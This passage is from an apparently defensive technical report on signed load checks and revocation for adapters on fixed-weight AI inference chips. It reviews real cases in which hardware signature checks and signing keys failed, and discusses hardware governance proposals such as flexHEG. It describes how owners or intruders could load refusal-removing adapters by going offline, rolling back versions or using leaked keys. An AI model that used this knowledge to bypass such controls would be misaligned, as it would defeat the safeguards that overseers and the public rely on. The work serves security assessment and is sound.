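If a signing authority discovers that an adapter it approved is harmful, it can revoke the adapter by sending the chips either a signed instruction to raise the version counter or a signed list of withdrawn hashes. The list is more precise because it can retire one adapter without affecting the others, but the chip needs storage for it and has to reject older lists. In a connected data centre, either method can take effect within minutes.

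Neither works on a device that never receives the message. An owner who prefers the withdrawn adapter can keep the device offline, and many owners will do so without meaning to. Petrie makes the same point about switching off whole chips, since a signal can't reliably reach one that is shielded and disconnected. The usual answer is to make approval expire unless the authority renews it. With a 30-day approval, a withdrawn adapter can run for at most another 30 days, but an honest owner has to connect at least once a month.

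Expiry by date requires a clock that the owner can't turn back. An accelerator card often gets the time from its host, which doesn't help if the owner controls the host. Petrie's blocks need no clock because they count operations. This works well for a busy machine, but it limits computing rather than elapsed time. At the HC1's 17,000 tokens per second, an allowance for one day of continuous use would cover about 1.5 billion tokens. A household that used a million tokens a day could make that last four years, provided the chip never lost power.

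The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a device that its owner switches off every night would need a new licence every morning. Petrie suggests satellite links or physically carrying storage devices when the network is down. Both methods have to carry data in both directions, because each licence is a response to a random number that the chip has just produced. That is practical for a remote data centre with staff but unrealistic for a toy or a household appliance.

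The vendor also has to decide what the chip does when an approval expires. Petrie's design stops the chip. A fixed-weight chip could instead drop the adapter and keep running the base model in its ROM, which would be much less disruptive for the law firm. But if the adapter was meant to strengthen weak refusals, dropping it would make the model less safe, and an owner could cause this just by staying offline. Stopping the chip is safer for that kind of adapter.

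## How signature checks have failed in shipped hardware

Researchers and criminals have bypassed signature checks in hundreds of millions of phones, five generations of AMD processors and fully updated Windows PCs without the manufacturer's private key. NVIDIA once accidentally lifted a restriction on one of its own graphics cards.

None of these products has an adapter slot, so the comparison is partly inference. But each failed at a step that a load check would also depend on, and several of the flaws lasted for years.

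| Case | Purpose of the check | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntrySign, AMD processors | Accept only AMD's microcode patches | Unsuitable hash function | Yes, through BIOS updates |
| AMD's Milan server processors | Run only AMD's firmware on the security processor | Signature covered the encrypted file instead of the code that ran | Partial |
| checkm8, iPhones | Start only Apple's software | Flaw in the boot ROM | Only in newer chips |
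| Nintendo Switch | Start only approved software | Flaw in the boot ROM | Only in newer consoles |
| BlackLotus, Windows PCs | Start only trusted bootloaders | PCs still accepted old signed files | Incomplete in March 2023 |
| NVIDIA RTX 3060 | Limit cryptocurrency mining | An official driver lifted the limit | NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but copies remained |

### EntrySign and the unsuitable hash function

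Microcode patches are the closest thing in ordinary computers to adapters. Microcode is a layer of low-level instructions that determines how a processor carries out a program's instructions. The base version is permanent, but processors also have a small writable memory for patches. Manufacturers added this memory to correct faults in chips they had already sold, and they became more interested in it after a division error in the Pentium embarrassed Intel in 1994.

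Anyone who controls the patches can change what the processor does, so AMD signs each patch and the processor checks the signature. In September 2024, Google researchers told AMD about a flaw, which they called EntrySign, that let them get around this check. MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), which carries AMD's summary of their report, says they loaded patches that AMD hadn't signed and forged signatures for patches of their choice.

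The problem was the hash function. A signature covers a file's hash, so if somebody can construct a second file $m'$ with the same hash as an approved file $m$,

$$H(m') = H(m)$$

then the signature on $m$ is also valid for $m'$. A sound hash function makes this infeasible even for someone who knows exactly how the function works. AMD had used CMAC instead, which does a different job. Two parties who share a secret key use CMAC to confirm that a message came from one of them. Its designers didn't intend it to resist someone who has the key, and that person can adjust a different file until the result matches.

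*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) reproduces Google's explanation of how serious the flaw in AMD's patch check was. Every processor needed a copy of the CMAC key to check patches, so extracting the key from one chip would have exposed all the others that shared it. The key was already public, because AMD had used an example key printed in a US government standard, from its first Zen processors until at least the fourth generation. AMD also used CMAC to confirm that the public key supplied with a patch was its own, so Google's researchers could forge that key too.

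The first Zen processors went on sale in 2017, and AMD added the fifth generation to its list of affected products in April 2025. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability* reports that this included both server and mainstream chips. An attacker needed administrator rights on the machine, and AMD said it had received no reports of real attacks. Most intruders would find those rights hard to get, but the requirement is less reassuring for an adapter slot, because the server's administrator is one of the people the lock may have to stop.

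AMD repaired EntrySign even though the faulty check was in the processor's ROM. The repair replaces the checking routine with one that uses a secure hash function. A separate security processor on the same chip ensures that the new routine is in place before the main cores can try to load a patch. AMD sent the first fixes to its customers confidentially in December 2024, about 12 weeks after Google's report. ASUS revealed the fix in January by mentioning it on a motherboard's download page, and Google and AMD published the flaw on 3 February 2025.

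The fix comes in the BIOS, the start-up software on a computer's motherboard, so each board maker has to test and distribute its own version. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) has 38 entries for that company's boards alone. As Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explained more than a year after the disclosure, an operating system update can't complete the repair without the BIOS update. A machine with an old BIOS can't verify the new signature format, so it can't install anything newer than the last microcode release in the old format, from October 2025, and it misses later fixes for unrelated faults as well.

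As a stopgap, recent versions of the Linux kernel check each AMD patch against a list of known SHA-256 hashes before loading it. This is a sensible precaution for machines waiting for a BIOS update, but an administrator can install a kernel without this check.

On servers with AMD's confidential-computing features, people who rent virtual machines can also check the attestation report to see whether the fix is active. A vendor of fixed-weight chips should offer a similar check, since customers otherwise have to rely on the provider's claim that it has installed an update.

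After EntrySign, an assessor should ask a vendor for the exact hash and signature algorithms, and for the published standard that recommends them for this purpose. Google's account describes AMD's replacement as a "custom secure hash function", and an assessor who saw the word "custom" in a vendor's documents would have reason to ask about it. The assessor should also ask whether the load check depends on a secret stored in the chip, as El-Hadedy's job gate does, because such a secret would be dangerous if every chip held the same one.

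These questions apply directly to the adapter slot, because an adapter signature would depend on a hash in the same way. A faulty load check on a fixed-weight chip might be repairable as AMD's was, though this is an inference. The repair would require a second trusted component that could replace the check before the host sends an adapter, and Taalas hasn't described one. AMD now owns Taalas, so it should be able to say whether the slot will use AMD's repaired design.

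### A signature over the wrong version of the file

AMD had another signature problem in the security processor itself. On Milan, its third generation of EPYC server processors, AMD encrypted some of the security processor's firmware and signed the encrypted file. The chip checked the signature, decrypted the file and ran the result. Anyone who could change the decryption key could therefore change the code that ran without changing the signed file.

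Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, showed that this attack was practical and needed only software. AMD had tried to protect the decryption key with a secret that was identical in every Milan chip. AMD had acknowledged the flaw in a 2021 bulletin that gave no technical details, and Shen and Qin were the first to exploit it publicly.

AMD got this right before and after Milan. On the first Zen processors, the signature covered the decrypted code. On the fourth and fifth generations, AMD signs the encrypted file but includes a hash of the decrypted code in the signed part, and the chip checks the code against that hash after decrypting it. A vendor's good record on one chip is therefore only modest evidence about the next, so an assessor needs to examine the particular chip on sale.

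An adapter could easily have the same problem. A supplier might want its adapter encrypted to keep competitors from copying it, and a chip might convert 16-bit adapter weights into its own format as it loads them. In either case, the assessor should check whether the signed data determines the exact values loaded into the slot. Nobody outside the company knows whether the HC1 encrypts or converts adapters, so this is an inference about a possible design.

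Milan's boot ROM also left firmware in memory after rejecting it, which helped the attack. A careful load check copies an adapter into the chip's own memory before verifying it, and should erase the copy if verification fails. An assessor can ask the vendor to demonstrate the erasure.

### Boot ROM flaws that nobody can patch

On an iPhone, the chain of signature checks starts in the boot ROM and continues up to the operating system. A flaw in the boot ROM lets an attacker take over before the chain begins. The flaw is also permanent, because neither an attacker nor Apple can rewrite that memory.

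In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX released checkm8, a program that exploits a flaw of this kind. According to CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, it affects Apple's A5 to A11 chips, which are in every iPhone from the 4S to the X and in some iPads, Apple Watches, iPods and Apple TVs. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) put the total at hundreds of millions of devices. When checkm8 was released, Apple had been selling affected phones for nearly eight years, starting with the iPhone 4S in 2011.

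Mascellino (2026), in *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*, reported in June that researchers had used a USB flaw to break into the next two generations of chips, the A12 and A13. According to TechSpot, this exploit and the earlier one together cover every iPhone from the 4S to the 11. The A13 chip in the iPhone 11 has an extra protection that complicates the attack but doesn't prevent it. Apple was still releasing new versions of iOS for that phone, so regular updates don't prove that the lowest layer of a device is secure.

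Both Apple exploits require physical access. That requirement does a lot to protect phone owners, who mostly worry about remote attackers. It would give much less protection to a consumer device with an adapter slot, because the attacker may be the owner, who already has physical access.

The Nintendo Switch is a clearer example of owners attacking their own devices. The console runs only software Nintendo has approved, and some owners wanted to run their own. In April 2018 Kate Temkin, a member of the Switch hacking group ReSwitched, published a flaw in the boot ROM of the console's Nvidia Tegra chip. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reports that she was also working on replacement firmware that owners could install by exploiting the flaw.

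SecurityWeek explains that the boot ROM's USB code let whoever was connected control the length of a copy operation. This old and common kind of programming mistake had a severe effect because it occurred so early in the boot process. Temkin writes in *Vulnerability Disclosure* that an attacker gained control before the chip had locked anything, which compromised the whole root of trust and exposed secrets stored in the chip's fuses. The flaw was in the Tegra chip itself, so it affected other Tegra products regardless of the software they ran.

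Two groups had found the flaw independently. TechCrunch notes that a team called fail0verflow had mentioned it in January, and that no patch could help the millions of consoles already sold. Nintendo later shipped revised consoles that were reportedly immune, according to Linux Today's *Nintendo Found a Way to Patch an Unpatchable Coldboot Exploit*.

MITRE's *Unpatchable Hardware Root of Trust*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, explains that if nobody can change the root of trust, nobody can fix faulty code in it or replace a compromised key, and the owner may have to take the device out of service. The alternative is to make more of the check replaceable, as it was in the EntrySign case. But then the mechanism that replaces it needs protection too, and on Milan that mechanism depended on a security processor with a permanent flaw.

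An assessor should ask how much of the load check is in unchangeable code, who outside the company has reviewed that code, and what data it accepts before verifying anything. The Switch flaw and the newer Apple flaw were both in USB handling. An adapter card in a server may have no USB port, but its boot ROM might still read data from the host, and the code that handles this data needs the closest review.

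The assessor should also find out who pays if the boot ROM turns out to be faulty. This matters more than usual on a fixed-weight chip, because replacing the chip also means replacing the model. Taalas's quick turnaround for new models suggests that a corrected chip could arrive fairly soon, but Taalas hasn't said whether a boot ROM correction would fit in the two metal layers it normally changes.

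### Old signed files that still work

Even after a vendor fully fixes a flaw, an attacker may still be able to exploit it by rolling the software back to a vulnerable version. BlackLotus, malware advertised for sale on hacking forums, did this on Windows PCs.

Secure Boot is the PC's version of the iPhone's chain of checks. The PC's firmware runs a bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, only if it has a trusted signature. In January 2022, Microsoft fixed a flaw in some Windows bootloaders that let attackers bypass Secure Boot. The BlackLotus malware brought its own copies of the flawed versions. PCs still accepted them because their signatures were valid and nobody had added them to the revocation list, the list of signed files to reject.

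ESET, the Slovak security company that analysed the BlackLotus malware, found that it worked on fully updated PCs more than a year after the fix for the Secure Boot flaw it exploited. This was the first publicly known case of criminals using the flaw. Once past Secure Boot, BlackLotus could turn off Windows' disk encryption and antivirus, according to Microsoft, and add the attacker's key to the ones the PC accepted.

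Revocation was delayed because a PC that rejects its only bootloader won't start, so revoking a widely used file too early can do more immediate damage than the malware. The seller boasted that revocation was impossible for the time being because the flaw affected hundreds of bootloaders still in use. WeLiveSecurity (2023), ESET's research site, confirmed in March 2023 that the old files were still missing from the latest revocation list.

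Rollback also explains why AMD could only partly repair Milan. AMD stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the version number, but the boot ROM still accepts the old signed version. AMD therefore relied on attestation, in which each chip signs its reports with a key derived from a secret seed and the firmware's version number. The derivation prevents old firmware from calculating the key for a newer version, so a server running the old firmware should be unable to appear updated.

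Shen and Qin defeated this as well. The chip prevented its firmware from reading the seed, but not from writing to the fuses that held it. Write access let them recover the seed and forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD hadn't released. So a renter on a Milan server can't be sure from a report that the EntrySign repair is active either.

AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, pointing out that the attack depends on the flaw it had disclosed earlier. That answer is weak because the flaw is in a boot ROM that AMD can't change, and the chip still accepts the firmware that exposes it. AMD advises owners who don't use attestation to secure the memory chip that stores the firmware and, if in doubt, to reinstall an official copy.

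A version counter inside the chip would have been a more direct defence, provided the chip checks that the counter has advanced. *Hello Again* (2026), a study of PC counters that bears on guessing Windows Hello PINs, reports that Intel systems read the counter back after sending the command to advance it. AMD systems didn't, so they couldn't detect whether the command had succeeded. An anti-rollback counter in an adapter slot needs the same check, although the study didn't test one.

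The most useful test is to load version 7 of an adapter on an ordinary retail chip, then try to load version 6, and repeat the attempt after cutting the power and after reinstalling the oldest firmware the chip accepts. Every attempt to load version 6 should fail. The assessor should also ask how long the vendor has taken in the past, after fixing a signed file, to make devices reject the old one. Microsoft fixed its file promptly enough, but more than a year later it had still not finished blocking the old one.

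Adapters should be easier to withdraw than bootloaders, since a fixed-weight chip can usually fall back on its base model. This is an inference, and it doesn't hold for customers whose product depends on the adapter. Their complaints could discourage a signing authority from withdrawing a popular adapter, so the authority should decide in advance what would justify withdrawal.

### An official driver that removed the restriction

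NVIDIA's mining limit failed without any attack. In 2021 the company launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a $329 graphics card for games. To discourage people from buying it to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, NVIDIA made the card slow down when it detected mining. Notebookcheck gives the limited rate as 25 million hashes per second, about half the card's unrestricted rate.

NVIDIA had told the press that the RTX 3060's limit on Ethereum mining was "not just a driver thing". According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, the limit was supposed to depend on a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. Then NVIDIA released driver 470.05 to software developers and members of Microsoft's Windows test programme. Reviewers who installed it found that their cards mined at 45 to 50 million hashes per second.

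The RTX 3060 driver lacked the complete code for the cryptomining limit, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* quotes a company spokesman as saying that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development", which removed the limit in some configurations. NVIDIA took the driver down, but other people had copies and it remained easy to download.

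The handshake may have worked exactly as NVIDIA designed it, since the driver came from NVIDIA and would pass a test of whether it was genuine. But the episode shows that the hardware depended on the driver to maintain the limit. If a vendor says its chip enforces a rule in hardware, an assessor should ask which component has final control, then test the claim with every host software version the vendor has released, including development versions.

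The same accident could happen with an adapter. A signing authority probably keeps some harmful adapters to test its screening, and a model's developer may experiment with one that removes refusals. This is an inference, since no public case involves such an adapter. If one of these adapters carried a signature that customers' chips accept, publishing it by mistake would do the same damage as driver 470.05, and deleting the download wouldn't undo it.

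The signing authority can limit this risk by approving development adapters only for the developer's own test chips. An assessor should ask for a sample of the vendor's development adapters and try to load them on a retail chip, which should reject them all.

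## Who holds the signing key

Most of the attackers in those cases didn't have the private key, so they needed a flaw in the signature check. Someone who has the key can sign a hostile adapter, and even a perfect load check will accept it. A buyer therefore has to know who the signing authority is, how it guards the key, and what happens to chips already sold if the key leaks.

### Choosing the signing authority

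Every possible signing authority leaves somebody who can still get a harmful adapter onto the chip:

| Signing authority | Main advantage | Who can still load a harmful adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Already builds the public key and the load check into the chip | The maker's own staff, or a supplier who fools reviewers with little knowledge of the model |
| Model developer | Knows the model and can test adapters on it | The developer itself, including its staff |
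| Device owner | Can approve useful adapters without asking anyone | The owner, or an intruder who gets the owner's key |
| Regulator | Has no sales to lose by refusing | The government, or a corrupt official |
| Several who must agree | One leaked key or dishonest signer isn't enough | Signers who collude, or a supplier who fools them all |

A provider that hosts its own chips can reasonably sign its own adapters, because its main worries are intruders and customers who rent the chips, and neither should have its key. PCs give their owners a similar role in principle. According to CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), a PC's owner puts the public half of a Platform Key into the firmware and uses the private half to control later changes to Secure Boot's list of trusted keys. This arrangement would fail on a consumer device meant to be secure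 against its owner, because the owner could sign an adapter that removes the safeguards.

The chip maker is the obvious alternative. AMD bought Taalas, so it would probably hold the key for any successor to the HC1. But a chip maker is paid by customers who want their adapters approved quickly. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that competition to release new chips usually leads to compromises in security testing, and that buyers are poorly equipped to notice. The model developer is better placed to judge an adapter's behaviour, but it may have no connection with the chip. Meta made the HC1's model, but there is no public evidence that it has any say over the chip's adapters.

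*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that government bodies can pursue safety with less commercial pressure. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the American security think tank CNAS, gives a less encouraging precedent. The US National Security Agency's Clipper chip was supposedly a security product, but it had a back door that gave officials access to private data. A government that controls the only key to the adapter slot could also refuse adapters for political reasons, and it would need enough skilled staff to review them.

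Requiring several signatures reduces how much a buyer must trust any one signer. Aarne and Petrie consider the hardest case, in which rival countries must trust the same chip. Each side could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. They think doubling the security hardware might be affordable if it raised overhead from, say, 5% to 10%. They advise against letting one bloc supply the only security processor for another's chips, because a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism could let the supplier restrict those chips later. A foreign buyer of a fixed-weight chip might worry about the chip's load check for the same reason.

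### The PlayStation 3 key

A signing authority can reveal its private key without anyone stealing it. Sony did so with its 2006 console, the PlayStation 3, which checked Sony's signature on games and system software. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), a talk given at a Berlin conference that December, showed that Sony had made a basic mistake in signing.

Sony used ECDSA, a common signature method that needs a new secret random number for every signature. Each signature gives an outsider one equation with two unknowns, the random number and the private key, which isn't enough to find either. Sony reused the same random number, so two signatures gave two equations in the same two unknowns, which was enough to calculate the key.

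In January 2011 George Hotz used a similar method to extract the PlayStation 3's master key and published it, according to BBC News' *iPhone hacker publishes secret Sony PlayStation 3 key*. A member of the group that had given the talk told the BBC, "there is no recovery from this". Sony could neither update nor revoke the first programs in the console's chain of checks. More than 35 million consoles had been sold by then, according to bushing and colleagues.

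Sony sued Hotz, who settled and accepted a permanent injunction. Sony also changed the bootloader in new consoles. But in October 2024, owners could still install modified firmware on any PlayStation 3 that had left the factory with version 3.56 or earlier, regardless of later official updates.

With some signature methods, a faulty random number generator can let an attacker work out the private key from the signatures, however well the key is guarded. An assessor should ask which signature method the authority uses and how it produces the random number. Some newer methods calculate that number from the private key and the file being signed, so they don't depend on a random number generator.

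### Stolen and misplaced keys

Theft of the key is the more familiar danger. In early 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and released some of the data it stole. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports that the release included two code-signing certificates, which NVIDIA had used to mark its drivers and programs as genuine. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted expired certificates for drivers, so criminals used them to sign malware.

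The hackers took the credentials of about 71,300 employees, according to SecurityWeek reporter Arghire. NVIDIA said it expected no disruption to its business, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*, but the stolen certificates mainly endangered Windows users. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) relayed advice that administrators write their own rules to filter out particular certificates, and quoted a security consultant who expected Microsoft to revoke them soon.

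An expiry date on a signing key is useful only if the chip enforces it. Even after the authority stops signing with a key, it has to guard that key for as long as any chip accepts it.

The 2023 theft from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, did more lasting damage. A ransomware group took 1.5 terabytes of data and began publishing it when MSI didn't pay. *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), from the firmware security company Binarly, lists firmware-signing keys for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 166. Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* puts the number of Boot Guard products at 116.

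Boot Guard checks a PC's earliest firmware before the processor runs it, using a hash of the manufacturer's public key held in chipset fuses that nobody can rewrite. Anyone with the leaked private key can sign altered firmware that passes the check, and affected machines will accept it for as long as they are in use. Binarly found no malicious changes in the firmware on MSI's website, so the leak is a lasting weakness, not evidence of an attack. Binarly said the leak affected devices from Intel, Lenovo, Supermicro and others, but Supermicro told PC Gamer (*Intel Boot Guard private keys have reportedly leaked*) that its products were not affected.

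The laptop manufacturer Clevo accidentally released its private Boot Guard keys. CERT/CC's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025) reports that the keys were in a public firmware update package. Clevo reportedly withdrew the package but had announced no fix by October 2025. Other companies sell Clevo's laptops under their own names, so owners may not know that Clevo made theirs.

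The standard protection is a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that creates a private key internally and signs files without releasing the key. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) recommends HSMs because firmware companies have stored private keys unencrypted or behind easily guessed passwords. If Clevo's key had never left an HSM, the company could not have included it in an update by mistake. An HSM would probably also have kept MSI's keys from the thieves who robbed the company.

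A hardware security module (HSM) signs whatever an authorised user submits, so an intruder who takes over that user's account could get a hostile adapter signed without seeing the key. A vendor who says only "we use an HSM" has therefore not fully answered a question about custody. The assessor also needs to know who can submit an adapter, who else has to approve it, and whether the authority keeps a tamper-evident record of every signature.

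### Sharing control of the key

An authority can make both theft and abuse harder by splitting control, so that the chip accepts an adapter only if a set number of key holders have signed it. The number matters a great deal. Suppose that five organisations each hold one key, each key has a 2% chance of leaking during the chip's life, and each organisation has a 10% chance of closing or refusing to sign. If the chip requires $k$ signatures and the leaks are independent, the chance that an attacker can get enough keys is

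$$\sum_{i=k}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.02^{\,i}\,0.98^{\,5-i}$$

The chance that honest signing stops follows in the same way from the 10% figure:

| Arrangement | Enough keys leak | Honest signing stops |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation, one key | 2% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five | 0.008% | 0.9% |
| All five | Below 0.000001% | 41% |

The inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Letting any of several bodies sign alone is less secure than having a single signer, while requiring all of them to sign gives each one a veto. Requiring a majority largely avoids both problems.

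Keys held by different signers may not be independent. Binarly found Intel and Supermicro devices that used the same Boot Guard key, which had leaked in 2022 with data from a Lenovo supplier. Binarly suspected that Intel was generating keys for manufacturers. If one contractor creates all five signers' keys, one break-in could expose them all. Shared control also gives little protection against a dishonest supplier if all five signers rely on the same review.

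### PKfail and keys meant for testing

Developers need to try out unfinished adapters, so a signing authority normally has a test key as well as its production key. The authority can guard the test key less carefully, as long as no chip on sale accepts it. For more than a decade, PC makers sold computers that accepted test keys.

American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies firmware to many PC makers, gave its customers sample Platform Keys for development, which they were supposed to replace before selling their products. In July 2024 Binarly disclosed that many had not, and called the problem PKfail. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) gives the initial count as 813 products. The certificates had names such as "DO NOT TRUST", but the firmware did not act on them.

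Matrosov and Pagani of Binarly searched 80,000 firmware images from more than ten years and found test keys in 10% of them, and still in 8% of those from the most recent four years. Of the 13,125 images that users then sent to Binarly's free checking service, 1,380 had untrusted keys. In an earlier talk, *PKfail* (2024), Matrosov and Pagani said that the affected devices included cash machines and voting machines, and that someone had already reported the same problem in 2016.

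The private half of the most common of these keys also became public in January 2023, when it appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. AMI had the last copies there taken down in June, but the Internet Archive had already saved one.

AMI told CERT/CC that it provides test keys for development, not production, which is true but didn't protect anyone. A warning in a key's name works only if somebody reads it. A vendor of fixed-weight chips can instead build retail and development chips with different public keys, and publish the fingerprint (hash) of the retail key. An assessor could then buy a chip from an ordinary shop and check its key against the published fingerprint.

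### Replacing a key that is fixed in silicon

PKfail was fairly easy to repair. The Platform Key is in rewritable firmware, so manufacturers could replace it with an update, and Microsoft and its partners released a tool for doing so. By October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found almost no vulnerable firmware that year. The MSI leak involved fewer products, but nobody can change the hash in a chipset's fuses.

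The load check needs a key that nobody can rewrite, so the usual compromise is to fix a root key in the silicon and use it only to approve working keys, which sign the adapters. The authority keeps the root key offline in a hardware security module (HSM). If a working key leaks, the authority approves a new one and instructs the chips to reject the old one. Some chips also contain several root keys, each with a fuse that can permanently disable it. Either way, a device that stays offline keeps accepting the leaked key.

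Rejecting a leaked key also invalidates every legitimate file signed with it. Sony could not simply block its old key, because the console would have refused games people already owned. An adapter authority can recover more easily if it has kept the hash of every adapter it approved, since it can then sign those adapters again with the new key.

The root key must also stay secure for as long as the chip is in use. In 2009 a hobbyist, Benjamin Moody, worked out the private key for a Texas Instruments calculator from its public key. The key was only 512 bits long, and the computation took 73 days on one dual-core processor. Today's longer keys are safe from that attack, but a large quantum computer could break the signature methods that most devices use. Matrosov and Pagani expect that moving PC firmware to quantum-resistant signatures will take years. A chip can't make that move if its ROM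 holds a root key for one of the older methods, so the vendor should say which method it chose and how long it expects the chip to stay in use.

### Proposals for hardware that refuses unapproved AI

Several researchers have proposed that AI chips in general should run only approved work. This is much more ambitious than a load check for adapters, but the researchers have had to consider who would approve the work.

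The most developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, describes a secure processor beside the AI chip. Instructions have to pass through this processor before the AI chip can run them, and it checks the work against a set of rules, which might limit the size of a training run or require a current licence. Several parties agree on the rules and jointly sign each update, so no country or company can change them alone. A sealed enclosure detects tampering and permanently disables the chip, even if someone has cut its power.

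Under the memo's standard, no attack, however sophisticated, should be able to bypass the check without destroying the device. No product described so far meets this standard. The memo predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, but in April of that year Aarne and Petrie still called flexHEG a proposed technology. CNAS warns that commercial security hardware generally isn't built to withstand a well-funded attacker who physically possesses the chip.

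An adapter slot needs a much simpler check than flexHEG does. The flexHEG processor has to work out what a large computation is doing, whereas a load check only verifies a signature on one small file. FlexHEG's joint signing of updates is still worth borrowing, and a fixed-weight chip could use it without the sealed enclosure. Without the enclosure, joint signing would protect against a rogue signer but not against an owner determined to tamper with the chip.

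The 2026 online post *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposes a simpler approach in which a GPU refuses to load a model without a safety certificate. The post compares this to the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a browser's certificate check protects its user, who has no reason to disable it, while the proposed check would sometimes restrict the GPU's owner.

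No one knows how to certify that a model is safe, as the post acknowledges. It suggests certifying integrity instead, so that a GPU would run models only as their developers published them. A fixed-weight chip already does this for the base model. But every adapter alters the model, so a strict version of the rule would ban them all, including the law firm's. An authority would still have to judge each adapter on its behaviour.

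The post describes CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, as the ideal place for the check. That would be quick to deploy, but NVIDIA's mining limit failed because of an official driver, and an owner can control the software on a server. One reply recommends building the check into the chip, as Apple does, but notes that NVIDIA's existing security hardware has probably been tested much less than Apple's. The post's author reports building a proof of concept on AMD's trusted execution technology and considers economic incentives a bigger obstacle than engineering.

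### Objections from owners and researchers

The broadest objection is that a signing authority gains power over what other people's machines can do. O'Gara and colleagues worry that governments could use such hardware for surveillance and to suppress legitimate activity. Surveillance is less of a concern with a load check, because the chip can verify a signature without reporting what it is running. Censorship is harder to rule out. Requiring several independent signers makes it harder for one of them to approve a bad adapter, but it can also make it easier to block a good one. Publishing the reasons for each refusal and allowing appeals would do more to protect good adapters from being blocked.

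Locking the chip can also hinder safety research. The experiments by Lermen, Qi, Hossain and their colleagues all involved making harmful adapters on purpose, and a locked chip would not have run them. Researchers lose little if the model is openly available, because they can use a GPU instead. But measuring how the HC1's unusual weight format affects safety removal requires loading such adapters on the HC1. The authority could approve a hostile adapter for named research chips only. Someone other than the vendor should decide who gets those chips, since the vendor may not welcome the results.

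The 2026 post suggests a different concession, restricting only models powerful enough to be dangerous. By that standard, an 8-billion-weight model from 2024 would probably need no lock against its owner, though one against intruders would still make sense.

Owners also lose the ability to repair a faulty base model themselves, because they can't install a corrective adapter without the authority's approval.

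Locking owners out may even attract attackers. bushing and colleagues compared the PlayStation 3 with other closed devices, and hackers had broken into 11 of them within 12 months of release. The PlayStation 3 lasted four years. Sony at first let owners install Linux, but it dropped the feature from new models and then, in April 2010, removed it from old ones with an update. According to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, the group that broke the console's security later that year was allegedly trying to restore the feature. The hackers had an interest in making this argument, and one console is weak evidence. Still, a vendor that offers owners a legitimate way to load harmless adapters gives skilled people less reason to attack the lock.

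Finally, the signer may shut down or stop supporting the chip. Taalas changed owners nine months after announcing the HC1, and Apple ended support for adapters. When CERT/CC asked Intel about PKfail, Intel replied that it no longer supported the products involved. A chip whose approvals expire after 30 days would lose its adapters within a month of the signer shutting down, although the base model would still run if the designer allowed it.

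A buyer can ask for a contract that obliges any new owner of the vendor to keep signing, or for a second organisation that holds a key and can take over. Some vendors might promise to unlock the chips when support ends, which would be fair to owners of an HC1, because anyone can download its model. For a chip with a dangerous secret model, unlocking would remove the protection when nobody was overseeing it, so the buyer should expect to be unable to load new adapters after support ends, and should pay less for the chip.

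### What the law says

No law in force in December 2026 appears to require a chip to refuse unapproved adapters. O'Gara and colleagues describe hardware licensing as something governments may choose in future, and the 2026 post does not explain why NVIDIA would agree to restrict its own products. The closest law is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties are due to apply from December 2027. It requires digital products to protect programs and settings against changes the user hasn't authorised, which gives vendors a reason to block an intruder's adapter but not one the user chooses to load.

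The law only partly protects people who remove a lock. In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Sony relied on the Act when it sued Hotz, but the case settled, so no court decided the question. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, and those from October 2024 cover some good-faith security research and some changes to phones and other listed devices. They don't mention AI adapters, and in the same round the Librarian rejected a request to exempt research on the trustworthiness of generative AI.

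It is also unclear whether section 1201 applies to an adapter slot, since a lock meant to preserve refusals controls what the model does, not who can copy it. A vendor that wants outsiders to test its lock can remove much of the doubt by publishing permission to do so.

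## Trusted execution and attestation

A remote customer can't tell which adapter is in the slot, even if the signing key is well guarded. The law firm may have been promised version 7 of its adapter, but it sees only the text that comes back. Attestation could give the firm some evidence of which adapter is loaded, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) could protect the software that loads the adapter or produces the attestation report.

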